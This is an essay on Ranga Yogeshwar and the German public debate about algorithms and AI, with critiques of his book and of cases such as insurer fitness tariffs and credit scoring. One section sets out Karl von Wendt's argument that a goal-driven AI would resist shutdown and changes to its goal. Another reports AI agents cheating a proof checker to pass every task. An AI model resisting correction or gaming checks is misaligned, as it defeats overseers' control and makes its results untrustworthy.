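# Ranga Yogeshwar on artificial intelligence and society in German public debate

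## Who is Ranga Yogeshwar, and what debate did he join?

Ranga Yogeshwar, born in Luxembourg in 1959, is a physicist and science journalist who presented *Quarks*, a science programme on German public television, for twenty-five years. His bestselling book *Nächste Ausfahrt Zukunft* ("Next Exit: Future", 2017), two television films and many talks also made him one of the better-known commentators in Germany on how algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) affect a democratic society. He explains AI but does not build or research it. He joined the debate after the head of a software company and a group of academics had already shaped much of its tone.

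### From particle physics to television

Yogeshwar is the son of an Indian engineer and a Luxembourgish artist, and he spent most of his early childhood in India. He earned a diploma in physics at RWTH Aachen University and worked at the Swiss Institute for Nuclear Research, the particle physics laboratory CERN in Geneva and the research centre in Jülich, according to his profile at the university H-BRS. He turned to journalism in 1983. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded three years later, he had done only a little reporting for Westdeutscher Rundfunk (WDR), the public broadcaster in Cologne, but suddenly became its on-screen "expert". "I would fail any casting," he told the station's magazine, *print* (2018), about that first appearance.

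He joined WDR as an editor in 1987 and later became head of its science department, as the H-BRS profile also records. His English CV, *Ranga Yogeshwar* (2017), gives no dates for that post, but it lists him as overseeing the science group and working independently since 2008. Some online biographies list him as head of the department until 2018, which conflicts with his working independently and is probably a confusion with his time presenting the programme *Quarks*. WDR first broadcast *Quarks*, then called *Quarks & Co*, on 14 April 1993, though he has written that it was in May. His last two editions, both on spaceflight, aired on 11 December 2018. He handed over to the chemist Mai Thi Nguyen-Kim and to Ralph Caspers, who already presented alongside him.

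WDR belongs to ARD, a network of public-service broadcasters that are independent of the government and funded by a household fee. Its science presenters are expected to educate viewers as well as keep them watching. In WDR's magazine *Print* (2013), Yogeshwar described viewers as "responsible citizens" who want to understand things in order to have a say in them, and he contrasted this with channels that chase the audience's supposed taste. The contrast flatters WDR, which publishes the magazine. But he also admitted there that ratings had helped *Quarks* early on by showing surprised managers how many people were watching. Schools used the programme too, with free scripts and a "Quarks box" for lessons.

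Such a presenter reaches people whom specialists do not. Yogeshwar gives an example in *Eigentlich kein Interesse*, an interview with Sonnenberg (2021) for the higher education magazine *DUZ*. During the Fukushima disaster of 2011, he improvised an explanation of the reactor on an ARD news special with a champagne bucket, a beer glass and a marker pen. As a physicist, he had doubts about this explanation, but ARD's editor-in-chief rang to say that he now understood. Yogeshwar's coverage of the disaster won him the German Television Award, according to a short biography by Telekom.

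Yogeshwar told Sonnenberg that a virologist knows far more about a vaccine than he does, but that he has more practice at explaining one. He said that most people don't have many scientific questions, and that when they do have one, they turn to someone they trust. As evidence, he said that two online events he did for the Futurium, an exhibition house in Berlin, drew more viewers than all its other appearances combined.

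The drawback of this kind of trust is that people place it in Yogeshwar himself rather than in his arguments. They still trust him when he moves from reactor physics, in which he trained, to AI and politics, where he relies on reading and interviews like any other journalist. By 2018 he was telling WDR that he was more than the nation's *Erklärbär*, or cuddly explainer, and now also spoke out on social questions.

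### Programs that follow rules and programs that learn

Much of what Yogeshwar and others speak out about depends on the difference between two ways of making a program. Suppose a computer has to decide whether a photograph shows a chair. In the older method, a programmer writes a definition of a chair, and the computer checks the photograph against it. *Erklärbare KI* (Wenke, 2026), a conversation with the Bremen computer scientist Rolf Drechsler, gives the definition as four legs, a seat and a back. If the program then rejects an office chair because it stands on a single column, anyone who can read the code can find the rule responsible and change it. A neural network instead learns from thousands of photographs that people have labelled. It guesses what each one shows, compares the guess with the label, and slightly adjusts a large set of numerical weights to reduce the error. After enough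 rounds it will usually recognise the office chair too, though its answer is a probability rather than a plain yes or no. It handles exceptions far better than written rules do, but nobody can look inside it and find a rule about legs. This opacity matters a good deal more when the question is whether a person should get a loan. In German public debate, "algorithm" covers both kinds of program, and Yogeshwar also uses it that way.

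### The German debate

Yvonne Hofstetter ran a company that developed AI systems for industry, and she warned against the kind of software it built. Hofstetter (2013), *Ein totalitäres System* ("A Totalitarian System"), appeared in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in June 2013, just after the press had revealed the American surveillance programme Prism. It describes "agents", programs that learn through rewards and penalties to find the most efficient solution to a task. In currency trading, such an agent recalculates the portfolio every minute and places the orders itself, while the human trader stays on as an "algo babysitter". The article also describes a plan for delivery traffic in French cities, in which every lorry carries an agent that bids for parcels based on distance, cost, congestion and load. The most economical bid wins, and the driver follows the resulting route.

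She claimed that this logic, in which software maximises one party's advantage, was spreading from markets into all social relations, fed by smartphone data. She said it was making people first predictable and then steerable. As a remedy, she proposed that individuals withhold their data, test whether voluntary renunciation can wear down a system that runs on self-interest, and educate the young in "heart and conscience" and not just for the labour market.

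Hofstetter is convincing on trading. She explained that firms skimp on testing because the market effect they hope to exploit may disappear before the tests are finished, and that many managers do not understand the programs they rely on. Her argument that this leads to totalitarianism is much weaker, since dispatchers told drivers where to go long before there were tablets. Her remedy also depends on people following an example, and few will do so if it means losing work. Hofstetter herself reported that those who refuse to take part are shut out, and that people without a Facebook profile have worse chances of getting a job.

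Two years later she joined eight others, among them the complexity researcher Dirk Helbing, the economist Bruno Frey and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in an appeal that became known as the Digital-Manifest. In *Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur* ("Digital Democracy instead of Data Dictatorship", a reprint of the 2015 text), Helbing, Frey and colleagues (2017) turned from the individual to how a whole society is run. They worried mainly about "Big Nudging". A nudge is a gentle push towards behaviour that some authority thinks good, such as eating better. With Big Data about each citizen, a government or a company can fit the push to the person so closely that the resulting decision feels like the person's own. Their main example was China's "Citizen Score", a points account that was to determine credit terms, jobs and travel. They gave thin evidence for it, citing "current reports"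 of a plan in one passage and treating the score as already in force in another.

They gave better reasons why such steering would fail even if the people in charge meant well. Nobody has a method for choosing which goal a society should optimise, such as growth, sustainability, long life or contentment, and people often learn only afterwards which would have been better. Improving one thing also tends to make another worse. Fitness bracelets, for example, might reduce heart disease but lead to more hip operations. Finally, a population solves problems well only while its members search and judge independently of one another, and they stop doing so if software judges for them.

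Helbing and colleagues therefore set out ten principles as a remedy, including decentralised information systems, filters that users control, greater transparency, social and economic diversity, and a "digital enlightenment" of citizens. The principles don't specify any law, authority or penalty. Some of the accompanying forecasts also look less plausible now. One was that algorithms would probably displace half of all jobs within ten to twenty years, but the first ten have passed without displacement on that scale.

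Paul Nemitz, a lawyer at the European Commission, and the journalist Matthias Pfeffer wanted AI governed by statute. In *Prinzip Mensch* ("The Human Principle"), Nemitz and Pfeffer (2020) argued that one cannot judge AI apart from its owners, above all Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. In their view, companies and governments already rule through technology, and this comes before any rule by machines that set their own goals. Markets and democracies both assume that free people exchange information and decide for reasons, so anyone who can manipulate the information or the people undermines both. Democracies also decide slowly on purpose, to leave time for reflection, which makes the problem worse because companies change the situation in the meantime.

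They proposed tougher competition law and a rule separating the platforms' businesses, modeled on the constitutional separation of powers. They also wanted to require messenger services and social networks to connect with one another, which would weaken the pull of the largest network. Their other proposals were systematic assessment of a technology's consequences and protection for whistleblowers.

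Nemitz and Pfeffer disagree with the Digital-Manifest mainly about ethical codes. Helbing and colleagues had asked in the manifesto for a code like the Hippocratic oath to govern experiments on people and society. Nemitz and Pfeffer welcomed an oath for engineers but thought it was not enough, and they accused the companies of encouraging talk about ethics to delay legislation. They conceded that democracies need innovation and growth, because unemployment and poverty feed populism. A rule that holds back a company can therefore also harm democracy.

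The experts whom Nemitz and Pfeffer cited disagreed by decades about when machines would set their own goals. Ray Kurzweil of Google gave even odds of human-level AI by 2029, while Stuart Russell of Berkeley expected it to take at least eighty years. The novelist Karl Olsberg thinks the danger from such machines should come first. Olsberg, whose real name is Karl von Wendt, earned a doctorate on AI in 1988 and founded several start-ups before he began writing thrillers about it. Interviewed by Heil (2024) in *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* ("Artificial Intelligence out of Control?"), he defined an uncontrollable AI as one that makes decisions and can get round every measure people take to correct or stop it.

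Von Wendt argues that an AI system needs no feelings or malice to resist being switched off. It needs only a goal, which can be any goal, and a model of the world that is good enough for planning and includes the system itself. Being switched off would keep it from reaching the goal, so its plan will include avoiding that. For the same reason, it will try to prevent changes to its goal and to gain influence. This would be harmless if people could specify exactly the right goal, but von Wendt thinks they cannot. He compares the difficulty with building a house, where the client has trouble saying what he wants, the builder has his own interests, and the defects come to light years later. These problems are worse with AI, because people understand it less well than they understand builders and cannot take it to court.

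Von Wendt would therefore stop developing general-purpose AI until researchers know how to control it, and put the money into specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and does not make plans. Heil objected that the AI researcher Yann LeCun regards the scenario as wild speculation based on doubtful studies, and that the columnist Sascha Lobo suspects talk of future catastrophe suits the AI companies because it distracts from present harm. Von Wendt replied that people should discuss the arguments and leave motives aside, which answers Lobo's objection better than LeCun's. He also granted that the models of early 2024, such as GPT-4, were not yet agents in his sense, because they did not make and pursue long-term plans.

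### What changed in 2025 and 2026

That reassurance is now less convincing. In September 2026 Tim Stockhausen reported on the engineering site ingenieur.de that Google DeepMind had set 100 AI agents to work on mathematical proofs. One agent found a gap in the system that checked the proofs, and 27 minutes later the agents had completed every open task by cheating. Other agents exposed the fraud but could not stop it. This is von Wendt's building defect in a new setting, since the tasks passed the check without the work having been done. It is still some way from a machine that resists being switched off.

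Von Wendt complained in 2024 that hardly anyone in Germany took the loss of control over AI seriously. Heil disagreed about AI risks in general, pointing to the German Ethics Council and to work in technology assessment, but agreed about loss of control. The complaint is now out of date, at least on television. In October 2026 a researcher, an ethicist and a digital expert argued about the risks on the talk show *Markus Lanz*, which the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger covered under the headline *Ist KI schon superintelligent?* ("Is AI already superintelligent?"). A month later ARD showed a documentary in which leading computer scientists followed the idea of AI as humanity's "last invention" as far as the possible extinction of civilisation. The Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's preview, *Nobelpreisträger über KI*, called it perhaps the most important television documentary of the year.

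Not everyone welcomes the tone. Daniela Gerd tom Markotten responded to the doom scenarios by demanding that technology bosses open up the "black box", according to the news agency report *Managerin an Techbosse* (2026). Hofstetter had made the same complaint thirteen years earlier, about programs that their users did not understand. Markotten, a former railway executive, became managing director of the Hasso Plattner Institute, a leading computer science institute in Potsdam, in August 2026.

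The state's role has also changed, and governments that are supposed to restrain AI are also in a hurry to expand it. The European Union's AI Act, which was still awaiting final adoption when von Wendt gave his interview, has applied in stages since February 2025, so the kind of binding law that Nemitz and Pfeffer wanted now exists. Germany also plans to quadruple its AI computing power by 2030, as Elke von Rekowski reported on the same *Künstliche Intelligenz* pages in October 2026, although data centre operators in Frankfurt, Berlin and eastern Germany are requesting many times the available grid capacity. Yogeshwar was still giving talks in September 2026, when he told a conference in Gummersbach, near Cologne, why people cannot avoid AI, as Weitzdoerfer (2026) reported in *„DigitalXchange“-Konferenz*.

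## Why does he think society is losing its say over technical progress?

Yogeshwar (2017), in *Nächste Ausfahrt Zukunft*, approaches the future mostly through his own experiences. He rides in a prototype of a self-driving car in Hanover, visits a cloning laboratory in South Korea and remembers the mobile library that his grandfather started in India. The book has about 400 pages in twelve parts, on subjects including privacy, nuclear power, migration and evolution. He dedicated it to Frank Schirrmacher, a publisher of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, which printed Hofstetter's warning in 2013. Schirrmacher died a year later. Yogeshwar would have liked to do the project with him, according to *#rp18 Speaker*, the announcement of Yogeshwar's 2018 talk at the digital conference re:publica.

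The book spent nineteen weeks on the *Spiegel* bestseller list and reached first place. *Next Exit Future*, Kiepenheuer & Witsch's page for foreign buyers, lists rights sales to China, Korea and Spain but not the number of copies sold. The Spanish edition, *Próxima estación* (2018), has nine parts and an epilogue and keeps the chapters on nuclear power. Anja Hauck, who reviewed the German original for *Physik Journal*, warned readers not to expect an overview of current research. She enjoyed the mixture of anecdote and fact and thought Yogeshwar was sceptical without being a pessimist about technology, but she did not test his argument.

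In the introduction and the first part, Yogeshwar argues that society is losing its say because machines have become closed to the people who use them and spread faster than people can adapt. He also argues that even experts can't see where this is leading, and that competition makes it seem too expensive to stop and think.

### The broken coffee machine

The first part opens in Yogeshwar's kitchen, where the automatic coffee machine has stopped working for the second time in eighteen months. His wife asks why it needs a microprocessor at all. The local dealer cannot repair it, so it has to go back to the manufacturer, and Yogeshwar makes coffee with a paper filter. As he pours the water, he notices that the machine had hidden the grinding, heating and measuring behind a silver casing, and that he had become a "button-pusher". He also had to follow what he jokingly calls blackmail before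 his first cup, messages on the display to empty the grounds that appeared without warning, usually when he was in a hurry.

He also cites sealed car engines, headlamp bulbs that only a garage can change and mobile phones without screws. He thinks manufacturers design products this way on purpose. He writes that Steve Jobs had special tools designed so that nobody could open a Macintosh with an ordinary screwdriver. In his view, people who could do almost everything for themselves have become dependent consumers within one or two generations.

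The coffee machine story illustrates dependence well, but it is a poor guide to AI. A technician at the factory can open the machine and find the fault, and a law could require the manufacturer to sell parts and manuals to everyone else, but no manual would make a neural network transparent. Yogeshwar could also go back to his paper filter, while a loan applicant whose bank relies on a scoring program has no such alternative.

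It is also not new for people to live with machines they do not understand. Yogeshwar's mother seems to have been quite happy with her small car. He says she blessed it with curry powder and rice, named it Leila loo and talked to it on cold mornings until the engine started.

### A hundred million users

Yogeshwar argues that technology used to change at about the pace of human generations, so people had time to get used to it. His first example is the electrification of Berlin. The city's first electric street lamps lit Leipziger Straße in 1882, but thirty years later only 3.5 per cent of homes had a connection. By the end of the 1920s half of the households had one, and half a century after the first lamps a quarter of the population still had no electricity.

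He then compares how long various inventions took to reach 100 million users. The telephone took 75 years, the mobile phone 16, Facebook 4.4, WhatsApp and Instagram 2.2, and the video game Candy Crush Saga 1.3. He calls this a new quality of change, driven by network effects, in which each new user makes a service more useful to the others and so attracts still more users.

The Berlin figures do not quite support Yogeshwar's account of slow electrification. Between 1912 and about 1932, the share of Berliners with electricity at home rose from almost none to three quarters, despite a world war and hyperinflation. The long wait came earlier, while companies were still building power stations and laying cables. A Berliner who was ten in 1912 would probably have had electric light by thirty. Yogeshwar also writes that our grandmothers and great-grandmothers experienced the future as a slow process,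 but many German women born around 1900 lived through two world wars and four or five political systems.

Comparing a telephone network with a free app makes even less sense. Every telephone needed a wire, an exchange and a monthly payment, whereas people could download Candy Crush over an existing network to devices they already owned. Its 1.3 years therefore leave out the decades that went into phones and the internet. The world's population had also grown, so 100 million people were nearly 4 per cent of humanity in the early 1950s, when the telephone reached that mark, but about 1.4 per cent in 2013. The starting dates vary too. Yogeshwar says Facebook passed a billion users within six years of its launch, which is right only if one counts from 2006, when it opened to the general public, but his 4.4 years to the first 100 million run from 2004.

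The main problem with the figures is that they measure how products spread, while his argument is about how people adapt to them. Nobody had to change how they lived to play Candy Crush, and anyone who tired of it could delete it.

ChatGPT supports his case better than any example on his list. OpenAI released it in November 2022. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million by October 2025, as Tech.eu reported that month in *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the figure at 1.2 billion in September 2026. Like Candy Crush, ChatGPT could spread quickly because it is free to try and runs on phones that people already own. But people use it to write job applications, do homework and ask about illnesses, and within months of its release teachers had to work out what an essay written at home still showed about a student's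 ability. They had no time to weigh the advantages and drawbacks first, which was Yogeshwar's complaint in 2017.

### Olsen, the ice trade and Kodak

Yogeshwar thinks that experts, who should be able to give some warning, usually fail to do so. His first example is Ken Olsen, the founder of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), who said in 1977 that there was no reason for everyone to have a computer at home. In the 1980s DEC was the second-largest computer maker in the world, with more than 100,000 employees, but by the end of the 1990s it no longer existed. Yogeshwar blames this on the company being blinded by its own success.

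He is not quite fair to Olsen. Olsen later said that he had meant a central computer that would run the household, and that he did not object to people owning a computer. That explanation is convenient, and he gave it after the remark had become famous. Still, DEC did see the market and brought out several desktop computers in 1982, but they sold badly, partly because they were not compatible with IBM's.

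One of Yogeshwar's cases is the natural-ice trade. At 23, Frederic Tudor of Boston had the idea of cutting ice from frozen lakes and shipping it to the tropics packed in hay, sawdust and blankets. A hundred tons survived one voyage to the mouth of the Ganges, and at its height Tudor's business had 150 ships. Yogeshwar writes that the traders clung to the old technology when the first refrigeration machines appeared, and that the industry collapsed around 1900. He adds that such machines belonged to a world foreign to Tudor, but Tudor died in 1864, decades before the collapse, and can hardly be blamed for it. The trade had lasted most of a century by the time it collapsed, and a merchant who left when the first machines appeared would have given up decades of profit.

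Kodak, which employed 144,000 people in 1988, is a better example for Yogeshwar's argument than he realised. He claims that its employees, who were used to working with chemical emulsions, did not understand that electronic parts could capture a picture. But a Kodak engineer, Steven Sasson, built a digital camera there in 1975. Yogeshwar also says the company stopped all film production in 2013, the year it came out of bankruptcy, but it kept making film in Rochester.

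The true story of Kodak fits Yogeshwar's own explanation of why experts fail. He says new technology tends to come from outsiders and devalues what the experts know. A senior chemist does not want to become an apprentice in electronics, and colleagues with the same fear assure one another that the change will never come. Yogeshwar once knew a dealer in mainframe computers who had employed more than two hundred people. At sixty, the dealer had one employee left and was dismantling the machines he had sold. Kodak had the invention but kept to film, which paid everyone's salary, and that looks much more like self-protection than ignorance.

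### His own forecast

If experts cannot foresee the future, Yogeshwar needs another basis for announcing that "tomorrow we wake up in a new world". He says that forecasts now seem impossible, because innovations in different fields reinforce one another and because people themselves change along the way. To defend his announcement, he would have to argue that one can predict a great upheaval without predicting its shape. This is reasonable, but the failed forecasts he has collected give no reason to expect more upheaval rather than less. Olsen, the ice traders and Kodak all underestimated change, while the people he mentions a few pages later, who expected holiday colonies on Mars and nuclear-powered cars doing 1,000 kilometres an hour, overestimated it.

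He makes one fairly concrete prediction himself. German carmakers employed about 750,000 people directly, and he asks whether such an industry could vanish or shrink dramatically. The next generation, he writes, uses a car now and then without having to own one, and congestion and pollution in the largest cities will severely restrict private driving in the coming years. But the number of registered cars in Germany rose from about 45.8 million at the start of 2017 to about 49.3 million at the start of 2025, according to the Federal Motor Transport Authority. The industry has since cut tens of thousands of jobs, mainly because of weak demand, electric motors and Chinese competitors. Car-sharing played little part. He was right that the carmakers were too confident, but he misjudged what would hurt them, much like the experts in his own examples.

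Yogeshwar suggests that professional futurologists should offer a money-back guarantee, payable after ten years. A guarantee on his own forecasts would fall due in October 2027. It would be hard to settle, because a published forecast changes the future, for instance by rousing people who then stop it from coming true. The historian Elke Seefried makes this point in her introduction to *2000 Revisited*, a volume on past visions of the year 2000. Yogeshwar gave a simpler answer in *We need to change*, an interview with Dohnke (2018) for the car-parts supplier Schaeffler. He said that we do not know the future but can define goals. If so, his case requires no forecast, only the claim that someone other than the public is already choosing the goals.

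### Progress without a vote

Yogeshwar thinks society is losing its say because the industrial countries are under a "compulsion to modernise". In the 1990s the American presidential science adviser John Gibbons summed up the mood as "go online or decline". In his view, companies and nations are so afraid of falling behind that they treat every painful step as an economic necessity and expect hesitation to ruin them. Decisions no longer come out of a broad conversation about values. Instead, the public hears that they are *alternativlos*, without alternative, a word so common in German politics that a jury of linguists named it the "un-word" of 2010. As economic pressure drives decisions, people lose sight of other possible futures, and the result is what Yogeshwar calls a gradual "democratic loss of control". He thinks universities, the arts and the media are under the same pressure.

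He argues that Silicon Valley is steering technical progress instead. It was taking more than 40 per cent of American venture capital, and its guiding idea, he writes, is that whatever pays off is good. When he visited a friend at Google, the open-plan offices reminded him of battery cages, and he found the staff extremely reserved. The visit shows that Google kept secrets, but he names no case in these pages of a parliament trying to decide something and failing. His examples are about people who were never asked, as algorithms spread from bank loans to the choice of a partner.

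The fear of falling behind is also better founded than Yogeshwar allows, and much of the evidence comes from his own examples. DEC and Kodak went under because they changed too slowly. He also recounts how rigid guild rules kept German clockmakers in the seventeenth century from working with scientists on the pendulum. Augsburg, which had licensed at least 182 master clockmakers between 1550 and 1650, lost its lead to London. Hesitation can ruin a single firm or city, but a whole society is in a different position. Photography did well without Kodak's dominance, and rules that bind all competitors let each slow down without losing to the others. Such rules are harder to get when the competitors are countries. The compulsion Yogeshwar describes is therefore real, but it comes more from a lack of common rules than from a false religion of growth.

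His counter-example is Bhutan, which in 1972 made happiness rather than growth the highest aim of national policy. He writes that its people feel included in shaping their future despite their poverty. But Bhutan also shows that a state can put values above the economy and still give its citizens very little say. A king with nearly absolute power set that aim, more than three decades before the country's first parliamentary elections, and around 1990 the government drove out tens of thousands of Nepali-speaking inhabitants.

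### Yesterday's future

A painting by the canteen stairs of the Chernobyl nuclear plant raises the same difficulty. It shows workers in heroic poses putting up electricity pylons, and to Yogeshwar it presents progress as everyone's shared work. He contrasts it with Apple and Google product launches, where the audience receives the future like a sacrament. He knows that the painting is propaganda. Tatiana Kasperski recalls in *Tschernobyl* (2026), an issue of the German political education journal APuZ, that the Soviet authorities presented the plant as the symbol of a glorious communist future. The workers in the picture had no more say over the reactor than Apple customers have over the next phone, and probably less.

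One part of Yogeshwar's book, "Wrong Turns. The Atom: Yesterday's Future", is about nuclear power. Its four chapters include reports from Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the last is on "the dreams of our fathers". He had gone inside the Fukushima plant in 2014 for a television film, and described it to Lomas (2014) in *Heading into Fukushima*, an interview for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Three of the six reactors had melted down, and nobody knew where the melted fuel was. In places the radiation was strong enough to destroy robots' electronics. The plant produced about 700,000 litres of contaminated water a day, and about 130,000 people from the region were still displaced. In the deserted villages he saw beer still in the vending machines and grass growing beside the petrol pumps.

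He told Lomas that the clean-up would take years, if not decades. That estimate has held up well. The operator, Tepco, recovered its first sample of melted fuel only in November 2024, and it weighed less than a gram. Tepco's staff had spoken to him openly about falsified data and neglected work, and he believed the company had changed.

Nuclear power is a strong example of a future that experts promised and could not deliver safely, but it fits less well with the idea that economic competition takes decisions away from the public. The Soviet Union built Chernobyl without market competition, and the West German state promoted reactors with a great deal of public money. The German public also won back its say. Protest began in the 1970s, and parliament passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and, after some wavering, a faster one in 2011. The last reactors closed in April 2023, about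 half a century after the protests began. The argument continues, and in 2026 the anti-nuclear campaign .ausgestrahlt complained in *ausgestrahlt magazin 66* that people in Europe are again promoting nuclear power as the next big thing.

### Reasons for optimism

Yogeshwar does not want to leave his readers frightened. In the introduction he cites an international survey in which only 4 per cent of Germans believed life would get better, and another in which 57 per cent thought new products and business ideas were arriving too quickly. He suspects that some of this gloom comes from a limited point of view. People also feared the railway and the car at first. Electrification helped more people learn to read and write, and the refrigerator improved what they ate. Even when he attacks economic growth, he grants that victories over disease and rising prosperity are good reasons to continue on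 the same path.

He also has a more ambitious reason for hope, which is that people today can change their world directly, whereas earlier generations often waited decades or even centuries for something new to reach them. He calls this a new freedom, and he calls using it well "reflected progress". In his story of Candy Crush, the speed of change left people no time to think, but here it sets them free. Both can be true, though probably not of the same people. A programmer who can reach a billion phones in a few years has a power that no earlier inventor had, while the owners of those phones have mostly gained another thing to get used to. Yogeshwar overlooks this difference when he writes that "we" are becoming the shapers of our world, although his whole complaint about democratic control depends on it.

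## What does he say algorithms and AI do to people and public life?

The programmers who can reach a billion phones also collect data from them, and Yogeshwar attributes much of their power to this data. In the chapter "The Digital Revolution" he recalls that when his family phoned his grandmother in India from Luxembourg, they had to book the call and wait hours for a few minutes of conversation. Now people are always connected, and he cites a figure of 2.5 billion gigabytes of data a day from their searches, purchases, journeys and heartbeats. He compares Big Data with steam power and electricity.

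### From the pendulum to the profile

Yogeshwar thinks the digital revolution rests on an old assumption, that we can translate the variety of life into streams of numbers. He traces this assumption to the mechanical clock. In the mid-seventeenth century Christiaan Huygens connected the clock to a pendulum, whose swings all take the same time, so the clockwork only had to count them. Exact times replaced vague terms such as dusk and daybreak, and people came to run appointments, factories and railways by the clock.

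He writes that only the pendulum's length determines how long a swing takes, but for small swings the time also depends on the strength of gravity. When the astronomer Jean Richer took a pendulum clock from Paris to Cayenne in 1672, it lost about two and a half minutes a day because gravity is weaker near the equator. Richer noticed the error because he could compare the clock with the stars. A data profile of a person also leaves things out, but it is often much harder to check. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

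A clock measures time, not people, so it explains only the first part of his argument. The work of the engineer Frederick Taylor, whom Yogeshwar mentions in passing, is a closer precursor of Big Data. Taylor timed workers with a stopwatch, set a quota and paid a higher rate per piece to those who met it. A company with enough data can do something similar outside the factory. It records what many customers did, finds which behaviours tend to precede others, and predicts what a new customer will do next. Then it varies a price, an advertisement or the order of a list, and keeps the version that works best. At this last step the company moves from predicting customers' behaviour to steering it, and it need not know why that version works.

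Yogeshwar moves too quickly from the claim that algorithms predict what people want to the claim that they control it. He advises readers who dream of beautiful clothes or distant journeys to ask whether the dream is really their own. He also quotes Google's Eric Schmidt as saying that the company knows where people are, where they have been and more or less what they are thinking. Schmidt said in 2010 that Google *can* more or less know what people are thinking, and he was talking about information that users had given it permission to use. Yogeshwar's best evidence is that online retailers mix random advertisements in with the targeted ones, because customers would otherwise feel watched. This suggests that the retailers often predict customers' wishes well, but not that they create them.

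He also fears that prediction will lead surgeons to operate on people before they are ill and police to suspect people before they have done anything. These cases differ more than he suggests. A healthy woman with a dangerous BRCA1 mutation may choose an operation because it greatly lowers her risk of breast cancer. She benefits from the prediction and decides what to do about it, while a police suspect does neither.

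### The insurer's discount

His most detailed example is the insurer Generali, which announced that it would record its customers' fitness, diet and lifestyle through an app. Yogeshwar finds the logic understandable, since people who live healthily cost a health insurer less and discounts attract them. But he writes that we will soon jog because the app tells us to, and eat fruit instead of chips to keep our premiums from going up. In his view, voluntary data sharing gradually becomes a compulsion to optimise oneself.

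He does not explain how a discount for some people puts pressure on the rest, but economists have a standard explanation. Suppose an insurer has three equally large groups of customers, who cost it €300, €400 and €500 per person a year, and it charges everyone €400. It then offers a premium of €300 to anyone whose fitness data show that they belong to the cheapest group. The remaining customers cost €450 on average, so the insurer has to raise their premium to €450. People in the middle group can now save €50 by handing over their data too. Anyone who still refuses pays €500, including fit people who value their privacy.

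The German programme was much more modest. Generali launched Vitality on 1 July 2016 for new customers of term life and occupational disability insurance, not health insurance (Generali, 2016). About nine in ten people in Germany have statutory health insurance, and their contributions depend on income. Joining Vitality was optional, and members chose which data to provide. They collected points for each activity and could rise from bronze to platinum status, according to *Dialog* (2016), a report on one of the group's insurers. According to another trade report, *Lifestyle und Fitnessboni* (2016), the collection of health data met with considerable scepticism in Germany, and the insurer was earning well from the programme.

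Klaus Müller, then head of the federation of German consumer organisations, shared Yogeshwar's suspicion. He told DocCheck, a website for medical professionals, that such monitoring might attract someone young and fit like a worm on a hook, but that experience with other insurance tariffs suggested the advantage would rarely last a lifetime. Generali still went ahead, and by February 2018 all its German life insurers offered Vitality and it planned to extend the programme to private health insurance, according to *Ausbau von Generali Vitality* (2018). A new version in 2020 added weekly challenges, with rewards from companies such as Zalando and Spotify. Members who exercised regularly could also get back up to €480 of the price of an Apple Watch, according to *Smart Insurance Initiative*.

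The Bund der Versicherten, an association of policyholders, sued over a disability insurance tariff that it called a *Datenfresser*, or data guzzler, and won on appeal in Munich, as *Weitere Schlappe für Fitness-Tarif Vitality* (2022) reported. In June 2024 the Federal Court of Justice also found two clauses invalid, according to *Streit um Fitness-Tarif*. One clause did not make clear how healthy behaviour affected the customer's share of the insurer's surplus, and therefore the premium. Under the other, healthy behaviour did not count if the data arrived late, even when the insurer's own technology had failed, as Aussiedlerbote explained.

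The second clause partly supports Yogeshwar. A customer could run every morning and still lose the benefit, because the tariff rewarded only recorded health. But the court objected to individual clauses, as a lecture announcement in Universität Münster's *Telematiktarife in der Berufsunfähigkeitsversicherung* (2024) makes clear, and insurers may still offer such tariffs. Generali stressed that the ruling did not affect the Vitality programme itself. The programme no longer seems to be the showpiece it was in 2016. In its list of the year's main events, Generali Deutschland's *Geschäftsbericht 2025* includes marathons, tennis and a partnership with the football club Eintracht Frankfurt as ways to encourage healthy living, but not Vitality. Insurance premiums have not created the general pressure to jog that Yogeshwar expected "soon".

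### Correlation and blame

In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-interview with Ranga Yogeshwar*, Yogeshwar raises a deeper objection to decisions made from data. He says people are handing over many decisions to mathematical models that correlate data, whereas the Enlightenment and the legal system rest on cause and effect. A court, for example, asks who did something and why. Yogeshwar's book has a twenty-page chapter called "The End of Causality". The title resembles a notorious claim by the American journalist Chris Anderson, who wrote in 2008 that "correlation supersedes causation" and that science could manage without theories. The philosopher Bruno Gransche thinks Anderson was wrong about science but takes the claim seriously as a challenge to experts, because their models and explanations would become obsolete if it were true.

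An invented example shows why a correlation that predicts well can still be a poor basis for judging a person. A bank reviews 10,000 past borrowers. Of the 9,000 who applied during the day, 270 did not repay, or 3 per cent. Of the 1,000 who applied between midnight and five in the morning, 100 did not repay, or 10 per cent. The hour of application is therefore a useful predictor. If the bank earns €300 on each repaid loan and loses €5,000 on each unpaid one, it lost €230,000 on the night-time group and would have done better to refuse them all.

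But suppose that 200 of the night-time applicants were compulsive gamblers, 80 of whom did not repay, and the other 800 were nurses and other shift workers, only 20 of whom did not repay. The shift workers' failure rate is 2.5 per cent, lower than that of the daytime customers. A nurse the bank refuses is a better risk than most of the people it accepts, but has no way of showing this, because the bank's reason, that the nurse applied at 3 a.m., is true. A gambler who hears about the rule can apply at noon. The bank also loses the €134,000 it would have made on the shift workers if it had found out why night-time applicants were riskier.

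This matters more as lenders find more things to correlate. ZEVEDI, a German research centre on digitalisation, points out that financial start-ups, unlike the German credit agency Schufa, could in principle use a person's entire digital footprint for a credit score. It adds that such scores might also be more precise or even "fairer". The claim is reasonable, because more data could separate the nurses from the gamblers in the example and help a young person with no credit history get a first loan.

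Knowing the cause would not settle what is fair, either. A serious illness can cause someone to miss payments, but many people would still object if a bank refused loans to the sick. For decades, insurers have charged young drivers more without asking whether a particular driver is reckless. Yogeshwar's argument is strongest where a decision implies blame, as in a criminal court, and weaker where a company is only setting a price. Researchers also continue to study causality. Philipp Bach, a statistician interviewed in the University of Hamburg's *How Can AI Recognize Causality?* (2025), studies whether machine learning, which traditionally concentrates on prediction, can also identify causes.

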